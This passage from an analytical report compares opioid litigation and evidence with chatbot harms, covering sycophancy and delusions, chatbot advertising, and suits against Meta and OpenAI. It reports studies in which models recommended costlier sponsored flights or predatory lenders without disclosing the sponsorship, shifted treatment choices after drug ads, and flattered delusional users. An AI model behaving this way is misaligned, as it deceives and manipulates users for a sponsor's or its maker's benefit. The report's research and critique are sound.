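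*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that chatbots often reinforced the beliefs of users who had become delusional. This supports the view that flattery can reinforce delusions, but a sample of delusional users can't show how many other people received similar flattery without harm. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use, concludes that the case evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is right about causation in general, but telling a frightened person that her neighbours are spying on her very likely affects her.

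### Natural experiments that could settle more

The triplicate study could estimate OxyContin's effect on overdoses because state paperwork rules had limited the drug's supply in some places for reasons unrelated to later overdoses. Chatbots also vary between places and between accounts for reasons unrelated to users' later outcomes, and researchers with the right data could use this variation to measure chatbots' effects.

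| Source of variation | Comparison | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Users who got a new model early and users who got it later | Date each account changed model; later surveys or health records | Most releases finish before slow harms can appear |
| Rollback or withdrawal | Users who lost a model and users who could keep it | Model history for each account; health before and after | People who keep a model may differ from those who don't |
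| Age limit | People just below and just above the limit | True birth dates; use of rival products | Turning 18 changes much else |
| State law | States with and without the law, before and after | Use by state; what each company changed, and where | Companies may change the product nationwide |

One chance to test for harm came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and only paying users got GPT-4o back. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. Researchers could compare the change in crises among free users with the change among all paying users, including those who never went back to GPT-4o. Including all paying users avoids comparing people by whether they chose to return to GPT-4o, but it dilutes the effect because most of them moved to GPT-5.

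A second change with a known date came that October, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 and, by its own estimate, cut poor replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. If such replies cause crises, crises should fall more after October than after August. Researchers would have to measure crises with data from outside the chats, because a warmer model may lead users to disclose more distress without causing any, and a classifier that reads conversations could mistake that openness for harm.

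Age limits allow a sharper comparison. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, so researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. Many other things change at 18, including school and access to adult health services. Subtracting the difference between the two age groups before the ban would remove the effects of these other changes, as long as those effects had stayed the same. Researchers would also need to know how many teenagers lied about their age or moved to another app.

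State laws come closest to the triplicate design. New York's rules for companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Researchers could compare emergency visits and suicides across states, weighting by how much people in each state had used companion apps before the rules. But if companies adopted the safeguards everywhere, no states without them would be left for comparison, and only the companies' release records would show this. Those records would also be useful because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, found that the behaviour of one OpenAI model reversed within two months in tests with simulated users.

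All these designs need many people. If two groups of 10 million people used different models for three months, about 625 people in each group would develop psychosis anyway, assuming a rate of 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If one model raised the risk by 10%, its group would have about 62 more cases, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A doubled risk would be clear with a million people in each group. Only the largest companies, or health systems working with them, could detect a modest effect on an outcome this rare.

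Smaller studies can still establish the order of events. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Reverse causation becomes more likely if delusions usually appear in the medical record before they appear in the chats, and less likely if they first develop in conversations where the chatbot agrees with each new step.

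### How far this falls short of the opioid evidence

Economists can estimate how many extra people died each year in the states more exposed to OxyContin, and two study designs with different weaknesses reach similar conclusions. No one can give a comparable estimate for any chatbot feature. The experiments support a narrower version of premise 5. Sycophancy makes people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, and they prefer it, so selecting models on approval or return rate is likely to produce some harm of this kind. The evidence on dependence is mostly correlational. The evidence on psychosis and suicide consists of individual cases, some of them convincing, without a comparison group.

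This gap is weak evidence that chatbots are safe. Alpert and colleagues published the triplicate study 25 years after OxyContin's launch, and they used existing death records and Purdue's internal launch plan. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and few records yet link its versions to its users' health.

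## Paid influence on advice: the Practice Fusion case and chatbot advertising

The chatbot evidence so far concerns companies that want people to use their own products more. A third party that pays to change what a product recommends has a different incentive. Suppose a man with back pain asks a chatbot what to take. The chatbot's maker may gain if he keeps chatting, whatever he buys. A painkiller company gains if the answer names its brand, even if the conversation is short. The two incentives therefore need separate evidence, and a rule against one could leave the other unaffected.

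Purdue's sales bonuses rewarded volume, but the company also paid for influence over Practice Fusion's software. That deal is the closest parallel in the opioid record to a sponsored chatbot answer.

### How Practice Fusion sold an alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money from drug companies. While a doctor had a patient's record open, the software could show a clinical decision support alert, a message suggesting a test, an assessment or a treatment. Drug companies paid for some of these alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes one such deal with a client it calls "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified the client as Purdue, according to RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*,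 and Purdue admitted its part later in 2020.

When Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013, one idea was to help doctors check for a history of substance abuse before starting a patient on long-term opioids, but the companies did not pursue it. By March 2015, Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of its leading opioid was falling because doctors had become wary. Practice Fusion then proposed a deal for an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release tablets and earned Purdue less.

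The director handling the account estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. Practice Fusion put the return on investment (ROI) at 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. The company understood that selling alerts on the basis of such returns was illegal. The director told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal." They would explain it to the client in person instead. Another internal email described the goal as "to sell it as a study".

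Under the March 2016 contract, Purdue agreed to pay $959,700. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage doctors to prescribe any Purdue product.

### What the marketers changed

Purdue's director of online marketing reviewed drafts of the alert with Practice Fusion's account director. In January 2016, the Purdue director asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping this would prompt them to reconsider the treatment later. The next draft listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change.

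The finished alert had three stages. It first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score. If the patient had repeatedly scored 4 or more out of 10, it then suggested a longer questionnaire. Finally, it called for a follow-up plan, with a menu of nine options. Staff at both companies read the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's new opioid guidance while designing the alert.

| Federal guidance, March 2016 | Practice Fusion's alert, July 2016 |
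|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain | Listed opioids on equal footing with the other treatments |
| Start with immediate-release opioids | Offered extended-release opioids even for patients new to opioids |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Could offer them after two pain scores of 4 out of 10 |

The law firm Crowell & Moring is more sceptical of the government's case. It points out that the menu also included physical therapy, biofeedback and non-opioid painkillers, and that the government discounted research the companies had cited. But the alert could help Purdue without praising opioids or pressing doctors to prescribe them. Although opioids were one option of nine and a doctor could ignore the menu, the alert made a risky drug look like an ordinary choice for moderate pain while the doctor was deciding what to prescribe.

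The alert appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. In a December 2016 presentation, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had appeared during 21 million visits and that prescribing was shifting toward extended-release opioids. It also reported that patients on those drugs were the least likely to have improved (39% were in less pain than before), though they may also have been the sickest. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program, but it continued. The materials Practice Fusion sent for her legal review did not explain the program's commercial purpose.

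It is less clear how many prescriptions the alert caused. The U.S. Department of Justice states that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But the alert's later stages appeared only for patients with recorded pain, so the doctors who saw them may have prescribed more because they treated more patients with pain. The comparison would have been far more convincing if Practice Fusion had switched the alert off for a random half of its doctors.

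In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The total included a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of nearly $1 million and civil settlements of about $118.6 million. The civil settlements also covered allegations, never tested in court, about thirteen other sponsored alerts and about false claims made to get the software certified. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges on condition that an independent organisation approve any future sponsored alert and that Practice Fusion publish documents about its conduct. According to the agreement, the department gave the company no credit for coming forward because it had not disclosed the scheme even after prosecutors formally demanded documents about the client.

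### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, its cheapest subscription. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Microsoft has also introduced ads in its Copilot chatbot (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026).

Google has announced ads for AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. Meta has announced that it will use conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads people see on its social networks, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. A chatbot can therefore serve advertisers without displaying ads itself. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports both plans and Meta's promise to exclude conversations about health, politics and sexual orientation.

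OpenAI makes the most detailed promises. It labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer. It matches ads to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the ads the user has interacted with before, but gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The architecture it describes fits this promise. One system writes the reply while another, which includes a language model that interprets the chat, nominates the ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system also runs auctions among advertisers, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

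OpenAI has quickly loosened its limits on ads in ChatGPT. In February it put ads at the bottom of answers and kept them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). This does not by itself show that OpenAI dropped its February restriction, because health ads could appear in conversations about other subjects. In October it began testing ads that appear while users wait for ChatGPT to finish processing (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

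A larger change came in September, when OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, which it describes in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. This need not break the promise about ChatGPT's own answers, but the user moves from a chatbot that is supposed to be neutral to one that represents a seller, and may trust the second as much as the first.

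Critics worry about which ads a chatbot shows, as well as what it says. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants assessed an imagined chatbot that targeted ads based on users' intimate disclosures. They feared that someone who confided a gambling problem would see casino promotions and someone in debt would see predatory loans. Keeping ads out of the chatbot's answers would not prevent either. Crossman, Weng and colleagues raise the concern in *Advertising and large language models* (2026) that patients increasingly trust medical advice from these systems, so advertising within them may affect which treatments patients choose.

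### Do models favour a sponsor?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritize airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When the customer wanted a recommendation, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise equal one. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

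In another test, the customer asked for a particular flight and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. Checking the answers for false statements would therefore have missed this omission. GPT-5.1 also recommended a sponsored predatory lender in 71% of trials.

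*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user, about one sentence, removed the preference for sponsors in every model. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and customers who don't suspect that sponsorship affects the advice have no reason to make it.

These experiments show how models behave when a company tells them to favour a sponsor, but they are not evidence that any company has done so. The models are also about a year old. In the test by Jiang's team, the newer GPT-6.1-sol largely resisted hidden sales instructions, though the other models did not.

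*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) covers a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that comes closer to Practice Fusion's alert because it concerns medical choices. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave twelve models 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. When models explained their answers in free text, they mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

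The ads mostly shifted recommendations among appropriate treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of plainly inferior drugs. This makes the effect less alarming for any one patient but harder to detect, because a doctor reviewing the answers one at a time would find little wrong with them. If OpenAI's system works as described, the model that writes the answer never receives the ad, so this effect should not occur. That could change if a user asks ChatGPT about an ad, because the ad's text may then become part of the conversation.

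### Do users notice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an eBook to keep. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. The detection score below is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

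| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

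Labels made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant, so the result gives little support to the hope of fixing sponsored answers with a label. But placing sponsored books first in the chat did not raise sales significantly above the search engine's level either. People's choices changed when the chatbot argued for a product. The separation that OpenAI promises, with ads near the answer but not in it, therefore matters much more than the label alone.

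The harm in this experiment was slight, and much less than the harm of an extended-release opioid that a patient did not need. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average. Participants who had been persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points.

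In March OpenAI reported that its ads had no impact on measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about the labelled ads, which people can see, but it cannot rule out influence on the answers. The low detection scores suggest that people often miss such influence, and those who miss it have no reason to trust the chatbot less.

### How close the comparison is

Practice Fusion's staff understood the difference between an advertisement and paid advice. In April 2014 an internal email warned the salesperson on the account that using a sponsor's money to influence clinical decisions "has legal implications", unlike a marketing program that displayed a banner. ChatGPT's ads, as OpenAI describes them, are banners. A user can see that a meal-kit company paid for the box under a recipe. Practice Fusion showed doctors what looked like neutral medical guidance, and patients did not see the guidance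 at all.

There is also no good evidence that sponsors are secretly steering health chatbots. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found only two studies of commercial structure or repeated brand selection in consumer health, and neither demonstrated systematic steering. It found stronger evidence outside consumer health. In one study of code generation, seven models systematically preferred certain providers and sometimes replaced the service a user had asked for without disclosing the change. This bias is worth correcting, but it is not evidence that anyone paid for it.

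The two businesses are more alike in how they make money. Practice Fusion's software was free to doctors because drug companies helped pay for it, and free ChatGPT increasingly depends on advertisers. In both cases, companies pay for influence over advice that other people rely on. Practice Fusion also promised independence in its contract, which said the alert would follow guidelines, while its staff and Purdue's were working to raise prescriptions. OpenAI has shown no comparable sign of bad faith, but a promise of this kind has to be checked against what the company does.

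Even if OpenAI keeps sponsors from influencing its answers, ads that pay by the view can still give it a reason to prolong conversations. That incentive can also combine with the incentive to tailor answers to advertisers. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of a model and releases the one that brings in more ad revenue. That version might ask more follow-up questions, or steer a conversation about feeling tired toward mattresses. Its answers would be more useful to advertisers, even though no mattress company had paid for them and the ad system was still separate. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent does not cover choosing a model by its ad revenue.

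### Evidence of influence on the answers

The most direct test is to compare answers to the same questions with and without advertising, as the Mount Sinai researchers did. A chatbot company could do this on a live product by randomly switching ads off for some users on the same tier and counting how often each advertiser appears in the answers. Comparing free users with paying subscribers would be less reliable, since they may use different models and ask different things. If a meal-kit brand appeared in 10% of answers about quick dinners without ads and 11% with them, detecting that difference reliably would take about 15,000 answers in each group, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily collect.

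This test would miss an influence that reached every user, such as a model trained to favour advertisers. To detect that, researchers could use difference-in-differences. They would measure the change in how often the answers mentioned a brand after it began advertising, then subtract the change over the same period for similar brands that never advertised. Companies often start advertising when they launch a product, which also brings reviews and news coverage, so the comparison brands would need similar publicity.

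The test should also cover the questions a chatbot asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated shoppers to examine how a sponsor could benefit from an assistant's choice of questions. An assistant that asks about comfort but never about budget will tend to recommend expensive products, even though its recommendation may fit everything the shopper told it.

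Internal records would show whether any such pattern was deliberate. The most useful would be those identifying the rewards used to train the answering model, the metrics used in each release decision (especially ad revenue), and the staff who can edit the model's instructions. Sales presentations and emails matter as well as contracts. Practice Fusion kept its projected return out of the written proposal, so an auditor who read only the proposal and the contract would have found a study that followed national guidelines.

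## Which legal claims succeeded against opioid makers, Meta and AI companies

Practice Fusion faced criminal charges, but most of the money that opioid companies have agreed to pay came from civil suits. Civil claims differ in what the plaintiff must prove. A state can win some of them without proving that the product injured any particular person, so a large judgment is not always evidence for premise 2 or premise 5.

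### Five claims and what each requires

All five claims in this table appear in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. States define these claims differently, so the wording here is approximate.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | How it might apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive trade practice | The company said something, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | The company advertises the chatbot as safe for teenagers when it knows otherwise |
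| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and so contributed to an injury | Nobody tells users that the chatbot may reinforce delusions |
| Defective design | The product is less safe than users expect, or its risks outweigh its benefits, and the defect caused an injury | A companion character pressures lonely users to stay |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused a foreseeable injury | The company cuts safety testing to meet a launch date |
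| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public | Heavy use among teenagers overwhelms a state's mental health clinics |

Each of these claims would focus on a different part of what happened with the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. A deception claim would depend on what OpenAI had told users about the model. A negligence claim would depend on whether a careful company would have released it after expert testers called it "slightly off". For a design claim, the plaintiff could cite the less flattering version that OpenAI restored within days as evidence that a safer design was feasible. A user who had suffered no injury would lose on negligence and design, but a state can often collect penalties for misleading statements alone.

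### The opioid trials

Nearly all the opioid cases settled. Public nuisance was the main claim in each of the few that reached trial, and the results conflicted.

| Plaintiffs and defendants | Result at trial | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson | 2019: judge orders payment of $572 million, later cut to $465 million | 2021: state supreme court reverses |
| Three California counties and Oakland v. four manufacturers | 2021: judge rules for the companies | The ruling ended the trial without any payment |
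| New York State and two of its counties v. Teva | 2021: jury finds Teva liable | 2022: Teva settles |
| Two Ohio counties v. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | 2021: jury finds them liable; 2022: judge orders payment of $650.6 million | 2024: state supreme court rules that Ohio law bars such claims |
| San Francisco v. Walgreens | 2022: judge finds Walgreens liable | 2023: Walgreens settles for $230 million |
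| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia, v. three distributors | 2022: judge rules for the companies | 2025: federal appeals court revives the case |

Oklahoma dropped all its claims except nuisance before trial. The trial judge, Thad Balkman, found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing had helped cause a public health crisis. In November 2021 the state's supreme court reversed his ruling by five votes to one. The majority held that Oklahoma's nuisance law covered crimes and harms connected with property, not the marketing of a lawful product. They reasoned that a manufacturer loses control of a product after selling it, so it cannot stop the nuisance the way a factory owner can stop polluting a river. They did not decide that the marketing was honest or harmless. Their reasoning about control applies poorly to chatbots, because OpenAI runs its model throughout every conversation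 and can replace it quickly.

The California ruling, eight days earlier, is a bigger problem for premise 2. The local governments wanted up to $50 billion from Johnson & Johnson, Teva, Endo and Allergan. Judge Peter Wilson ruled that they had not shown how many opioid prescriptions were medically inappropriate, or that false marketing had caused the inappropriate ones. He in effect refused to infer harmful use from heavy use, because more prescribing might simply have meant that doctors were treating more pain.

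The triplicate study would not have filled this gap, because Alpert and colleagues estimated deaths resulting from the launch of Purdue's OxyContin, while the counties had to connect four other companies' statements to improper prescriptions. California was also one of the states where OxyContin's launch had been weakest.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about nuisance claims, partly because state laws differ. Ohio's supreme court held that the legislature had replaced this kind of nuisance claim with a product liability statute, which has stricter requirements. In the West Virginia case, the federal appeals court concluded that the state's courts would allow a nuisance claim over opioid distribution. A nuisance suit against a chatbot company could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another on the same facts.

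### Why large settlements do not prove a theory

In 2021 the three largest drug distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle opioid lawsuits, and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion. The next year CVS agreed to pay about $5 billion, Walgreens about $5.7 billion and Walmart $3.1 billion. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing.

A company can reasonably settle even when it expects to win. Suppose it has a 20% chance of losing $50 billion and would spend $1 billion on the litigation. Fighting would cost it $11 billion on average, so settling for $9 billion would be cheaper. Johnson & Johnson's conduct fits this reasoning. It won in California and Oklahoma in November 2021, but still went ahead with the national settlement in February 2022. That settlement also covered thousands of suits with different claims, so one cannot infer from the total which claim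 worried the company most.

The size of Purdue's settlement depended mainly on how much money it and the Sacklers could be made to contribute. Under the plan that took effect in May 2026, the family is to pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue about $900 million. The Supreme Court had rejected the earlier plan because it would have shielded the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not consented. The new plan shields them only from lawsuits by creditors who accept it. Knoa Pharma, Purdue's successor, must operate for public benefit. Purdue's guilty pleas establish much of what it did, but no jury ruled on the states' civil claims against it.

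### Two verdicts against Meta

In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost two jury trials in two days. The Los Angeles case concerned a woman known as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively from early childhood. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury blamed Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube for her depression and anxiety, and held Meta 70% responsible. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube owed $900,000 (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)).

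Kaley won on negligence and failure to warn. Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, one more than California requires. For both claims, the jury had to decide whether the companies' conduct had harmed her specifically, which is harder to prove than harm to some unknown number of teenagers, though one person's case cannot show how common such harm is.

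The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the two phases of the state's case against Meta. In the first, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's law against unfair and deceptive practices. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The penalty was based on deception and did not require injury, so a teenager who had enjoyed Instagram and come to no harm could count as a violation.

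In the second phase, the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, decided the nuisance claim himself. He found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. Some of the evidence came from Meta's own files:

- A May 2020 presentation included a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and less time spent.
- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of the teenagers using Instagram each week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it late enough to displace sleep.
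- A June 2019 test found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to people it classed as "groomers".

These findings come close to premises 4 and 5 for a different product. The evidence on how much harm social media caused was weaker than the evidence on design. The health scientist Zachary Ward estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern because of social media. He also attributed to social media 21% of the cases of children with at least one such concern. These figures imply that nearly half of all children had a concern, so many of those cases were presumably mild. Ward adjusted for other causes recorded in a state survey and drew on published studies, but he had no natural experiment like the triplicate rules.

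Biedscheid's estimate also covered every platform. He accepted that Meta shared responsibility with Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, and that many people benefited from Meta's products. He concluded that Meta was a significant contributing cause of the damage and had to repair its share.

### What the New Mexico judge ordered

On 6 August 2026, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment for young people, according to Ortutay and Yu (2026). The money is for a five-year abatement fund. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it to paying for an environmental clean-up, because New Mexico law generally does not allow damages for this kind of nuisance. The fund therefore pays for future services rather than compensating anyone for past injuries.

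Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, about three hours a day. PBS reported that the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for these features, and that Meta said it would appeal. The time limit would affect the heaviest users, including the 1% of the state's teenagers on Facebook who spent nearly five hours a day there. It would do little to prevent harms that can happen within minutes, such as a criminal threatening a boy over an intimate photograph.

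New Mexico also asked the judge to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, but he refused, according to PPC Land. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had testified at trial that Meta could train these algorithms towards users' long-term interests instead of relying on short experiments. His testimony was good evidence that a better design was possible, but writing one into a court order is much harder because a judge would have to choose the metric and keep it up to date.

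### Meta's settlement with the states

Later that month, Meta went on trial in Oakland against California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. On 26 August, less than ten days into the trial, it settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and Washington, D.C. The settlement is a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, while *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives $18 billion. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

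The states are certain to receive $12 billion, which they can spend on work such as youth mental health and after-school programs. Most of the rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties through settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. If they do, Meta must also tighten its limits on teenagers' use. The condition can lapse if a new rival app attracts at least five million teenagers for 30 minutes a day over four months. This arrangement addresses the problem that a teenager whom Instagram turns away at midnight can open TikTok, and it gives Meta a reason to press for rules that bind its competitors.

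The design terms affect several of the features that New Mexico's judge had criticised:

| Feature | What Meta must do for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Limit access and notifications at night |
| Length of use | Limit daily time and show prompts to pause |
| Feed | Offer a chronological version that is not personalised |
| Social comparison | Hide counts of likes and reactions by default, and bar certain cosmetic-surgery filters |
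| Age | Within a year, distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a required accuracy |

An independent auditor will check compliance with the settlement. The terms do not restrict infinite scroll, and the personalised feed stays on unless a teenager switches it off. Individuals and school districts can still sue. The settlement limits engagement-driven design without establishing that the design caused harm. The New Mexico judge, however, had made that finding three weeks earlier.

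### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 in the state circuit court in Highlands County. Four of the ten counts rely on the state's unfair and deceptive practices law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each misled user as a violation, as the New Mexico jury did, OpenAI could owe up to $1 billion for 100,000 users. The other six counts allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

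Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT "to keep users hooked into conversations by any means". It says that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data, raise its market value and lead users to buy more expensive subscriptions. ChatGPT allegedly prolongs conversations by agreeing with users, suggesting further topics and presenting itself as a friend. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This suggests that ChatGPT tends to agree with users, but doesn't prove it, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions.

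Florida's best example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT allegedly told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one at once. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. The purchase makes the financial motive more plausible, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI trained the model to sell upgrades this way.

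The internal evidence in Florida's complaint came from journalists, court testimony and former employees' public statements. Much of it concerns GPT-4o's first release in 2024. OpenAI allegedly moved the launch to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety tests to one week. An employee recalled that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Florida also cites an email in which Jan Leike, who ran a safety team, told the board that OpenAI put product and revenue first and safety third. According to the complaint, the company had promised that team 20% of its computing power but gave it 1% to 2%.

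This evidence supports the negligence claim better than the engagement claim. It describes hurried testing, most of it a year before the update that made GPT-4o notorious for flattery. Florida does not cite the A/B test before that update, or the return rates that employees had described to the New York Times. Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people, but OpenAI and the employees both describe it as a side effect of rewarding what users liked. OpenAI could still have been negligent in causing that side effect, but that would not be the deliberate scheme Florida alleges.

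The state also cites a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that linked longer use to loneliness. OpenAI's lawyers can argue that loneliness led to the longer use.

### Eight more states and the private suits

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same outside lawyers helped bring the suits, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints, so the suits are not the result of eight independent investigations (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

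The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it told parents and the public ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted with suicide and violence. They describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to increase engagement and build dependency. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a count about tests of autonomous agents. Including Florida's case, nine state courts may now rule on similar claims, so OpenAI could win most of the cases and still face a very large penalty.

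Private plaintiffs have to prove their own injuries. The Raine family's suit over their son Adam's death combines claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated it with other California cases in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Another plaintiff in those cases, Jacob Irwin, says ChatGPT gave him a delusional disorder. His lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions to prolong engagement (Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*).

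*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI. The count is unofficial, and the post's list of states includes Pennsylvania, although the Pennsylvania complaint it links to is against Character.AI. Google is a defendant in *Gavalas*, the suit over Gemini, and was a defendant in several cases over Character.AI, whose technology it had licensed.

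### Free speech and Section 230

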